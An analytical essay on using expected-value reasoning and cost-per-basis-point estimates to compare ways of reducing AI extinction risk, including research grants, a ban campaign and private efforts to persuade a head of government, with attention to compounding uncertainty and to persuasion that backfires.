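# Expected-Value Reasoning About AI Extinction Risk and the Persuasion of Powerful People

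## The question and the units used to answer it

Expected-value reasoning is a way to choose between actions with uncertain results. The person choosing lists the possible outcomes of each action, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and compares the actions' probability-weighted sums. Some people who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could end the human species use it to decide where money and effort should go. For example, a donor with $1 million who wants to lower that risk could pay a few researchers to study how to keep AI systems under human control, buy advertising for a public campaign, or support a candidate for office who favours regulation. The donor could also fund a year of attempts to reach one head of government, which would involve a small staff, travel, briefings for advisers, and much time with people the leader already trusts. An intervention is any deliberate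 effort to lower the risk, and these four have little in common except their cost and purpose.

The last option belongs with the others because of who decides what happens to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) holds that halting the race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. That would be difficult, but only a small number of people could commit those companies and governments. According to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI told his staff that he was open to slowing the company's pace, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, published a call for slower development. Governments can also act abruptly. The Forecasting Research Institute's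 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models with one directive.

It is less clear which few people matter. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and could stop on their own. That would make a chief executive worth approaching. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* says, by contrast, that the companies cannot slow down until the United States and China want them to, in which case the person to approach would be a president. Neither view gives any reason to think that a stranger with $1 million can change such a person's mind.

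### Counting in basis points

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With outcomes worth *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … For the donor the value of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The usual unit is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point, so that a fall from 10% to 9.99% is a fall of one basis point. That sounds like nothing. But about 8.3 billion people are alive, and one ten-thousandth of 8.3 billion is 830,000, which is the expected number of deaths that one basis point of extinction risk represents before anyone counts the people not yet born. (One also has to fix the period. A basis point off the risk before 2100 is a smaller achievement than a basis point off the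 risk for all time, since the danger may simply return in the next century.)

Suppose that the research grant has a 95% chance of lowering the risk by 0.02 basis points and a 5% chance of achieving nothing. All figures in this example are illustrative. The grant's expected value is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 basis points. Suppose also that the year of attempts to reach a head of government has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, that success would lower the risk by 50 basis points, and that failure would change nothing. Its expected value is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 basis points. The attempts to reach the leader have more than twice the expected value of the grant, although they will almost certainly fail.

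Dividing the money by the expected reduction gives the cost per basis point, which is about $53 million for the grant and $20 million for the approach. This makes it possible to compare options of different sizes, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable, and the ranking here depends on the approach's chance of success. If that chance is one in 2,632, the two options tie. At one in 5,000, the approach costs $100 million per basis point and the grant is much cheaper. So the donor has to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from a chance of one in 3,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could have learned to do that from experience, since nobody has approached three thousand heads of government.

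Each reduction in such a sum has to be a counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the intervention and what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid the same researchers, the donor's million only frees that foundation's money, and what counts is whatever the foundation then does with it. Similarly, a prime minister who signs a treaty after a briefing may have been about to sign anyway. If the chance of a signature was 30% before the briefing and 31% after it, the briefing added one percentage point, even if everyone involved remembers it as decisive.

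They also have to be marginal effects, meaning the effects of the next dollar or hour rather than the average over everything people spend. The two can differ greatly. On the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to choose charitable projects by evidence and calculation, a commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) does a great deal of good, but that after tens of billions, further money would probably achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar. If the guess is right, a donor who arrives late and reasons from the average could be wrong by that factor. Returns may fall even faster with advice to a head of government, since the first trusted adviser to raise the subject does something that the tenth cannot.

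Funders have used cost per basis point for some years. In the thread *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, readers debated what a 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk was worth, and one participant had come to care more about how people reached their figures than about the figures themselves. The proposal for a *.01% Fund* sought projects that would, if all went well, reduce risk by a basis point for between $100 million and $1 billion. Its author added in September 2022 that this range was fairly off-the-cuff. A commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* thought that work on slowing AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point. At these prices, the donor's $1 million buys a reduction of between 0.001 and 1 basis point.

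### How large the risk is

Estimates of the total risk differ even more. The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 18% that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts suspects that the sample has too few people from the leading companies. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a different event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within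 five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 5%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record of accuracy) put it at 2.4%, as Insider.gr reports.

Individual estimates vary more than the medians do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the risk at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AI company AMI Labs, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list estimates from three people who have worked at AI laboratories. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown before then. Irving says about 50%, without a date, and Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, says more than 10%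 within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and considers that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives estimates of 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Amodei for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control but gave no number in the remarks quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). When a Swedish newspaper polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare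 är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Others share the third group's view. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure a hunch expressed as a percentage, because nobody has measured anything, there is no agreed method, and averaging many baseless numbers yields another baseless number. Hinton, who supplies one of the most quoted figures, says that anyone who gives one is making a wild guess. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, given the researchers' survey question, produced a median estimate of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%.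 Language models learn from human writing, including the published surveys, so their agreement probably reflects that writing rather than independent judgment.

The objection is right that the numbers record how worried people are, and no one should treat them as frequencies. The donor still needs probabilities, because any choice about the million, including leaving it in the bank, implies some view of the odds. But the donor needs to know the total risk much less than people would assume from the public argument about it.

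### Total risk and the risk that an act removes

The choice depends on how much an act changes the risk, and a person's estimate of the total risk does not determine that. The total sets a ceiling, so someone who puts the risk at 2% cannot think that any act removes more than 200 basis points. Below the ceiling, the size of the reduction depends almost entirely on how the act works. To use illustrative figures again, one act might remove 1% of whatever the risk is, perhaps because it prevents a kind of accident that accounts for a hundredth of the total. Another might cut the odds of extinction (the probability of extinction divided by the probability of survival) by 1%. At high levels of risk, this second pattern is roughly what one would expect if there were many separate routes to extinction, so that if one were closed, extinction would usually still happen by another.

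| Total risk before the act | Basis points removed if the act removes 1% of the risk | Basis points removed if the act cuts the odds by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.01 |

Someone who shares Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate could thus value an act at either 100 basis points or 0.01 basis points. In the second case, the most pessimistic person has the least reason to support the act, and someone who puts the risk at 2% has two hundred times as much reason.

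Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give a rough sense of how much a large change in the world might affect AI risk. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow, a gap of 800 basis points. If the world is on the rapid path, an act that raises the chance of the slow path by one percentage point would remove 8 basis points of catastrophe risk (a wider category than extinction). That calculation assumes that the difference in speed causes the whole gap, which the forecasts do not establish. If progress turns out slow, dangerous systems may also be harder to build than anyone thought, and a leader who imposed a slowdown would not make them harder to build. The 800 basis points are therefore better read as a generous guess at the effect of slowing down than as a measurement.

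Estimates of the total also depend on assumptions about what other people will do. Williams says his 70% holds only without regulation or a slowdown, but many forecasters don't state their assumptions. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology, so their low numbers don't show that regulation is unnecessary. A person might say 3% because she expects presidents and prime ministers to act in time, and she could then have a stronger reason than most to fund the briefing that persuades one of them to act.

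Putting a figure on that briefing is difficult for two reasons. The first is that its effect on a single person is hard to estimate. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to decide how much philanthropists should pay to reduce existential risk, rates randomized trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. Approaching a leader has one advantage, because anyone can see whether the leader acted, whereas nobody can observe a one-basis-point change in risk. But nobody can see what the same leader would have done without the briefing, and the chance of success is the product of several uncertain probabilities.

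The other difficulty is knowing whether the leader's response will lower the risk or raise it. A president who comes to believe that superintelligence is close and immensely powerful may conclude that his own country must build it first. Research and campaigns can also backfire, but few of them depend so much on how one powerful person interprets the argument. In the example above, the approach had one chance in 1,000 of lowering the risk by 50 basis points. If it also had one chance in 1,000 of raising the risk by the same amount, its expected value would fall from 0.05 basis points to zero. If the bad response were even slightly more likely than the good one, the donor would do better not to fund the approach.

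## Calculating the expected value of persuading one person

Effective altruists usually compare whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk, with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. It splits the value of an extra dollar into three ratios, which *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) defines as follows:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
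- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk from AI is 1,000 basis points, that the world spends $200 million a year on reducing it, and that 1% more spending would solve 0.01% of the problem. An extra $2 million, a 1% increase, would then remove 0.1 basis points of risk, at a cost of $20 million per basis point.

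The framework's appeal is that nobody had to say what the $2 million would pay for. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives this as the organisation's reason for using it. Cost-effectiveness is extremely hard to estimate directly in political advocacy and original research, so the guide assesses the problem more broadly.

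Leaving out the details requires an assumption about returns. If nobody knows how much effort a problem needs, even to within many orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being enough. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* treats a 10% chance per doubling as ordinary. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Few problems that people seriously consider are that intractable, so tractability should rarely differ between them by a factor of more than 100, and a rough guess at it introduces limited error. A commenter on the essay called this an assumption for people who know little about the problem, and gave a case where it fails. When COVID-19 appeared, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while doubling it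 from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a great deal.

A single head of government fits the assumption even less well. A thousand times the budget won't get the donor a thousand times as many meetings, because the leader has limited time, and past some point more requests probably make the staff less willing to grant any. The assumption also requires a kind of ignorance that the donor doesn't have. She knows who the leader is, what he has said about AI and whom he listens to, and an average drawn from problems in general leaves out that information.

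It is also easy to draw the boundaries of the problem in the wrong place. *ITN 201* (2025), an essay on how people misuse the framework, describes estimates that take importance from a broad problem and neglectedness from a narrow one. Someone proposing to brief a prime minister can do this without noticing if they count the importance of all AI risk but only the efforts of the three people trying to reach that prime minister. The essay also shows how widening the goal can inflate an estimate. In its example, a project to vaccinate 100 people adds 100,000 more in a war zone to its mission. Its importance rises about a thousandfold while its tractability, by the rule of thumb, falls by at most a hundredfold. The project then looks ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people. Someone could inflate the estimate for briefing a prime minister in the same way, by changing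 the goal to getting the prime minister to end the AI race.

Neglectedness is also hard to judge. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) proposes counting the resources behind a particular solution rather than a whole problem, which would favour private approaches to leaders, since few people attempt them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. But a commenter on the first essay noted that a solution may be neglected for a reason. He was applying to a company that makes biological sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. It had almost no competitors using that molecule, but a great many selling the same kind of test. Similarly, very few people ask leaders for an hour to discuss extinction, but they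 compete with the many others who want an hour of a leader's time.

### The chain of probabilities

Where the framework fits badly, *ITN 201* suggests weighing the expected effects and costs of the intervention itself. For an attempt to persuade one person (the target) to do one specific thing (the ask), that means following the attempt from the first contact to the change in risk. The expected reduction is

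*a* × *p* × *d* × [*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*] × *c*

where *a* is the chance of getting access to the target, *p* the chance of persuasion given access, and *d* the chance that the target acts, given persuasion. The bracket holds the effect of the action on the risk. With probability *q* the action lowers the risk by *B* basis points, and otherwise it raises the risk by *H*. The last term, *c*, is the counterfactual share of that effect.

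Suppose the attempt costs $2 million, *B* and *H* are both 20 basis points, and *q* is 0.7. The bracketed term is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 basis points. The table gives the other figures, which are also illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's envoy gets a proper conversation with the target | 5% | 5 in 100 |
| The conversation persuades the target | 20% | 1 in 100 |
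| The target carries out the ask | 30% | 3 in 1,000 |
| Net effect of the action on the risk | 8 basis points | 0.024 basis points |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 0.012 basis points |

Two million dollars for 0.012 basis points is about $167 million per basis point. In 10,000 such attempts, one would expect between ten and eleven to cause a helpful act, four or five to cause a harmful one, and the other 9,985 to change nothing. (With 830,000 expected deaths to the basis point, the price is still only about $200 for each expected death avoided, which is a reason to look hard at the inputs before admiring the result.)

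Access has to mean a conversation long enough to make the argument, since a handshake at a conference gives no chance to persuade anyone. Estimates of the chance of persuasion differ. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the plan of a group that briefs legislators and campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, says that a single honest conversation is often enough to bring someone on board. That would make the 20% estimate for persuasion too low. However, the people in those conversations had agreed to have them, and many were legislators, who give up much less by supporting a campaign than a head of government does by slowing down a national industry.

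A target can also agree and then do nothing, which on these figures is more than twice as likely as agreeing and acting (7 in 1,000 against 3 in 1,000). A commenter on ControlAI's plan, also published as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026), suggested that politicians may be good at saying reassuring things that have no effect on what they do, and may reassure people who hold the opposite view just as well. According to the plan, branches of government seldom take bold positions on their own and see them through. So the 30% chance that a target who agrees will act may be the most generous of the three estimates, even though it is also the highest.

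A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who has funded work on AI policy, finds almost all the AI policy interventions he examines as likely to do harm as good. Since this calculation treats benefit and harm as equal in size, those odds would make the bracket zero.

The counterfactual share tends to be lower when persuasion and action are more likely. The leaders who are easiest to reach and persuade are probably those who already worry about AI, and they are also the most likely to act without the donor's help. An envoy who gets a meeting within a week should probably raise the estimates of persuasion and action and lower the counterfactual share. But if *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is right that policymakers are unworried mainly because nobody has talked to them, a first conversation could be decisive,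 and half would be too low a share.

Each probability in this calculation must be conditional on the steps before it. Someone who uses the overall rate at which politicians carry out strangers' requests for the third step counts the difficulty of persuasion twice. Any plan can look hopeless if it is split into enough steps and each is given a modest unconditional probability.

### Research and a public campaign in the same units

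The illustrative research grant described earlier removes 0.019 basis points of risk for $1 million, or $53 million per basis point, which makes it about three times as cost-effective as approaching the leader. This figure can be checked against 80,000 Hours' scoring system, whose scores convert into the amount by which one more person working on a problem reduces existential risk. The listed results range from 0.1 basis points a year for the best problems down to 0.00001. At an illustrative $200,000 a year per researcher, a basis point costs between $2 million and $20 billion. The grant pays for five such researchers, each of whom removes about 0.004 basis points, well inside the range. But the range covers a factor of 10,000, and 80,000 Hours calls the conversions extremely approximate and advises against relying on them.

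For a public campaign, there is at least a published guess. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* puts the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% on a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% on $500 million. The plan describes these probabilities as mostly gut feeling. It also lists six barriers, including making AI extinction risk one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries, and ensuring that the major powers either join the ban or are unable to defy it. If the campaign has to clear all six, a 10% chance overall requires an average chance of 68% at each barrier, given that it has cleared the previous ones, which seems high for barriers this large. One reader thought that ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances and asked to see a forecasting record.

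Converting the 10% into basis points requires three more illustrative assumptions: the campaign takes three years, a ban would on balance remove 200 basis points of risk, and half of the campaign's chance of success is counterfactual. On these assumptions, $150 million buys a risk reduction of 10 basis points.

| Option (illustrative) | Cost | Expected reduction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
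| Approach to one leader | $2 million | 0.012 basis points | $167 million |
| Research grant | $1 million | 0.019 basis points | $53 million |
| Public campaign with a 10% chance of a ban | $150 million | 10 basis points | $15 million |
| The same campaign with a 1% chance | $150 million | 1 basis point | $150 million |

The campaign comes out well ahead if one accepts its 10% chance of success. It falls behind the research grant if that chance is below about 2.9%, and behind the approach to the leader if it is below about 0.9%. Much of the campaign's advantage comes from the size of its effect, since a ban enforced by major powers would do more than one leader's act. Anyone who thinks the right leader could bring about such a ban almost alone should enter a larger effect in the leader's row, and probably also a smaller chance that the leader acts.

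The average also makes the campaign look too cost-effective. The first $50 million a year buys ten percentage points, while the next $450 million buys twenty, so the later money costs four and a half times as much per point. On the assumptions above, that later spending costs about $68 million per basis point, which is worse than the grant. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, the two published figures imply about six points per doubling and no chance of success below roughly $16 million a year. A donor's $2 million would then make a difference only if other funding brought the total above that threshold.

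### How the uncertainties multiply

Each input in the chain is a guess, and *ITN 201* warns that multiplying many guesses roughly multiplies their noise. We can calculate the combined noise if we make a standard assumption about how the errors are distributed.

Suppose each of the five factors in the chain (access, persuasion, action, net effect and counterfactual share) is lognormal. This means its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be three times the central guess as a third of it. Suppose also that the top of each factor's 90% range, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, is ten times the bottom. For access, with a central guess of 5%, the range would run from about 1.6% to 16%, which is a fairly confident estimate for something nobody has measured.

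Each of these ranges spans a factor of ten, which is a width of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Multiplying independent factors adds their logarithms, and the width of the combined range grows with the square root of the number of factors. For five factors the width is √5, or about 2.24, so the combined range spans a factor of 10^2.24, or about 170. This is less than the 100,000 from multiplying the five ranges together, because all five guesses are unlikely to be badly off in the same direction. If the median is 0.012 basis points, the 90% range still runs from about 0.0009 to 0.16, and the price from about $13 million to $2.2 billion per basis point. The research grant and both versions of the campaign fall within that price range.

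The mean of such a product is also much higher than its median. For one lognormal factor, the ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If the top of each factor's 90% range is 10 times the bottom, σ is about 0.70, and the ratio for the product of five factors is e^(5σ²/2), or about 3.4. Nearly half of the mean then comes from the most favourable 5% of cases.

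Expected value is a mean, so this matters for the ranking. If the donor chose each number in the chain as a middle guess, the expected reduction is not 0.012 basis points but about 0.041, and the price falls from $167 million to $49 million. The approach to the leader now narrowly beats the research grant. (The grant's figure may need the same correction, if it too came from multiplying middle guesses.)

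But four of the five factors are probabilities or shares, which can't exceed 1. A lognormal with a median of 50% and a tenfold range puts the counterfactual share above 100% about one time in six. The error is negligible for access, because 5% is far below the limit. Capping all four at 1 lowers the ratio of mean to median from 3.4 to about 2.8, which raises the price back to about $60 million and makes the grant the better option again. The ranking has now changed twice because of the shape of a curve that nobody has data on, while the donor has learned nothing new about the leader.

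The lognormal is an even worse fit for the net effect, because it can't take negative values. When an action could raise the risk, the sign of its effect is uncertain as well as the size, and a model that makes every factor positive rules out the possibility that the attempt does net harm. It would be better to give the chance of a helpful response, the benefit and the harm separate distributions, with the probabilities kept between 0 and 1.

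Independence is also a convenient assumption. *ITN 201* points out that errors in the inputs can easily be correlated, and recommends asking what view of the world would push several inputs in the same direction. One person usually makes all five guesses, and someone hopeful enough to plan a trip to see a president is likely to be hopeful about each step. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range would span the full factor of 100,000. Such errors also tend to make the most attractive option look better than it is, which is a reason to correct high estimates downwards before acting on them.

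### What the chain leaves out

The chain uses one probability of action, regardless of when the attempt happens. In practice, a leader may ignore the subject for years and then have to make a decision within a week. Suppose that a target who accepts the argument has a 10% chance of acting in an ordinary term of office and a 60% chance in a term that includes a serious AI accident, and that four terms in ten include one. The average is still 30%. But if a donor already has a relationship with the target when the accident happens, the chance of action is 60%, while a donor who starts afterwards may be unable to get a meeting. A donor therefore can't use a single probability to decide whether to spend the money now or hold some back.

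The chain also has no term for the people who speak to the target afterward. According to ControlAI's plan, officials form their positions largely through conversations with colleagues, advisers, confidants and family, and through the news they follow. A leader whom the envoy persuades may hear days later from a minister who thinks the country must win the race, and could change their mind before the decision. ControlAI also expects officials to ignore, or even purge, a small faction if no one else asks for a ban. If so, a public campaign and a private approach are partly complements. A campaign that raised the chance of action from 30% to 60% would double the value of the approach, and comparing the options separately misses that effect.

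The chain leaves out some benefits of approaching a target. It assigns zero value to a target who agrees but doesn't act, yet that person may bring up the subject with other heads of government, appoint an adviser who takes it seriously, or introduce the envoy to someone better placed. ControlAI says of its own fundraising that a warm introduction from someone a donor trusts works much better than a cold email, and the same is probably true of presidents. A well-connected target could therefore be worth approaching even if his office has little power over AI, though the chain would rank him near the bottom.

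A failed attempt can make later ones harder, which reduces the expected value of trying. Suppose that a better-prepared group, with an envoy the leader already trusts, could try next year with an expected value of 0.1 basis points. The first attempt has a 4% chance of reaching the leader and failing to persuade him. If such a meeting halves the value of the later attempt, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 basis points. In 95% of cases the envoy never gets in, and if the months of requests irritate the staff enough to cut the later attempt's value by a tenth, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 basis points. Together the two losses come to 0.0115 basis points, nearly as much as the first attempt's expected value of 0.012. These figures are illustrative like the rest, but they suggest that a clumsy search for access could do more expected damage than an unsuccessful meeting, because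 it is so much more common.

### Finding out what the target believes

The chain also assumes that the donor decides once, at the start, to spend the whole $2 million. She could first find out more about the target. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when one decides after learning something instead of before. 80,000 Hours gives it as one reason to try work that nobody has tried, since a neglected problem may turn out to be easier than people thought. With a single target, the most useful thing to learn is how he would respond if he believed that superintelligence was near.

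In this example, nothing improves the result as much for as little money as investigating the leader first. Suppose the donor can pay someone $100,000 to read the leader's speeches and talk to former aides, and so learn with certainty whether the leader would respond helpfully or harmfully. She then goes ahead only if the response would be helpful, which has a probability of 0.7. The expected reduction rises from 0.012 to 0.021 basis points because she avoids the harmful responses. Her expected cost falls to $1.5 million because she has a 30% chance of not spending the $2 million. The cost per basis point therefore falls from $167 million to about $71 million. No real inquiry is so reliable, but one that is right 80% of the time for either kind of leader still lowers it to about $89 million.

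This inquiry has to be about the individual. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* reports that legislators' responses depended more on personal background than on party, so knowing someone's party is a poor substitute for knowing the person. A reader of ControlAI's plan talked to two state-level politicians about AI and found one sensible and easy to talk to, while the other worried about the United States winning the race. A few conversations with people who know a politician might tell an envoy which kind to expect.

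The $100,000 inquiry is worth paying for only if it gives the right answer more than 70% of the time. At or below that accuracy, the expected value stays at zero or above even after a warning that the leader would respond badly, so a donor who goes ahead whenever the expected value is positive would almost never change her mind because of the inquiry.

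## When persuasion could raise the risk

If the chance of a good response is low enough, the donor should leave the leader alone, however cheap the meeting. The cut-off is easy to find. In the chain of probabilities, the leader's action removes *B* basis points of risk with probability *q* and otherwise adds *H*, so the attempt has positive expected value only if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*. Collecting the terms in *q* gives

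*q* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When *B* and *H* are both 20 basis points, as in the illustrative $2 million attempt, it is 50%. If a harmful action would add 40 basis points, it rises to 67%, and at 60 it is 75%. So someone who thinks a new arms race would do three times as much harm as a slowdown would do good should want to be more than 75% sure that the leader would choose a slowdown rather than an arms race before trying to persuade him.

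The table keeps the other illustrative figures as they were and changes only *q*.

| Chance that the action lowers the risk | Net basis points removed by the action | Expected basis points removed by the attempt | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.024 | $83 million |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.012 | $167 million |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 | $333 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no reduction at any price |
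| 0.4 | −4 | −0.006 | the money buys extra risk |

The chances of access, persuasion and action do not appear in the break-even formula because they multiply good and bad results alike. An envoy whose better contacts double the chance of access from 5% to 10% doubles the expected benefit when *q* is 0.9 and doubles the expected harm when *q* is 0.4. A more persuasive envoy, or a plan to visit ten such leaders instead of one, would also increase whichever result is expected, so the number of meetings is a poor measure of progress. Below the break-even point, spending helps only if it raises *q*. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 turns an expected harm of 0.006 basis points into an expected benefit of the same size.

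The formula also uses the same counterfactual share for good and bad actions, which may overstate the benefit of persuasion. Suppose the leader already worries about AI and would have taken half of the helpful actions anyway, but would never have thought of the harmful ones without the envoy. With *q* at 0.7, the net effect is 0.7 × 20 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 basis point, compared with 4 in the original calculation, and the break-even probability is 67%.

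### How a response turns harmful

The argument that AI could cause extinction rests on two claims, that AI will become immensely powerful and that nobody knows how to control it. A politician can accept the first and ignore the second, because politicians already understand and want power. Suppose a conversation convinces half of all targets that AI will be powerful, and 60% of those also come to believe it is dangerous. If those who accept both claims try to slow AI down and those who accept only the first try to speed it up, *q* is 0.6. An envoy who gives a more impressive demonstration of what AI can do, but explains the danger no better, will convince more people that AI will be powerful and may lower *q*.

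A person who accepts the danger may also decide to build the technology before someone less careful does, as Elon Musk did when he helped found OpenAI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. The same fear prompted that year's letter to President Roosevelt. Rotblat then confided in colleagues and so started Britain's bomb project, according to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

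A rival project does harm even if its founder is careful. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom guesses that the first team to build successful AI should ideally be many years ahead of the next, so that it can slow down at the end and add safety measures. If the leader has a two-year lead and a newcomer then finishes six months behind it, the time available for caution falls by three quarters.

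A target can also choose a bad policy with good intentions. A president who hears that AI is a matter of national survival may fund more chip factories. In the same talk, Bostrom guesses that faster progress in computer hardware is bad on balance because it would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing, though he calls this far from a knockdown argument. The president may instead back a law that drives AI development to a country with weaker rules, and then regard the problem as solved.

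Persuasion could also make the issue partisan. A well-known politician who adopts a cause brings supporters to it but also gives opponents a reason to reject it. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so if the two parties are of similar size, neither can ratify one alone. A president who won ten extra votes from his own party and lost twenty from the other would have made ratification less likely, even though his speeches would seem successful. Bostrom describes a similar problem in science. People who oppose funding for a technology may come to seem anti-science, and researchers who might have helped with particular safeguards may then not want to work with them.

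Finally, a useful action can displace a better one. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services in poor countries, governments feel less pressure to provide good ones. Similarly, a leader who sets up an AI office under a loyal aide may take responsibility for AI away from a regulator who was about to do more. If the office removes 20 basis points of risk and the regulator would have removed 30, the leader's action raises the risk by 10 basis points, even though it looks helpful to everyone present. The counterfactual share in the chain is then −50%.

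Nobody has measured how often any of this happens to people who brief leaders about AI. The Rotblat story shows that one of the mechanisms is real, but it is little evidence of how common it is. Someone studying a particular leader can still look for signs of each mechanism by checking how he has treated earlier technologies with military uses, whether he tends to start new agencies, how the opposition treats his favourite causes, and who is already working on the subject.

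### The doomed climber

In all these cases, someone takes the wrong action or gets in the way of a better one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne claim in *AI Safety* that safety measures can also raise the expected harm by working as intended. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

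The version for AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen. (The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the world is expected to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone it.
- One should not do what one expects to make things worse.

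It follows from these premises that one should not provide the safety measures, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

The first premise to test is that failure is certain. Suppose that the first failure would do 100 units of damage without a measure, and that with it a later failure would do 150 units but has probability *f* of happening. The measure is worth having if 150*f* is less than 100, so it needs a better than one in three chance of preventing failure altogether. If the later failure would be a hundred times worse than the early one, that chance must exceed 99%. So when the damage grows quickly, the argument can still hold if failure is slightly less than certain.

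Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will ever be that good. It depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off-switches. It requires precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if safety and danger grew at the same pace, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, with worse results as the systems became more powerful. These are good reasons to think that failure is likely if AI keeps getting more powerful without limit. They do not apply if the world stops AI from getting more powerful, which is often what people who approach a head of government are asking for.

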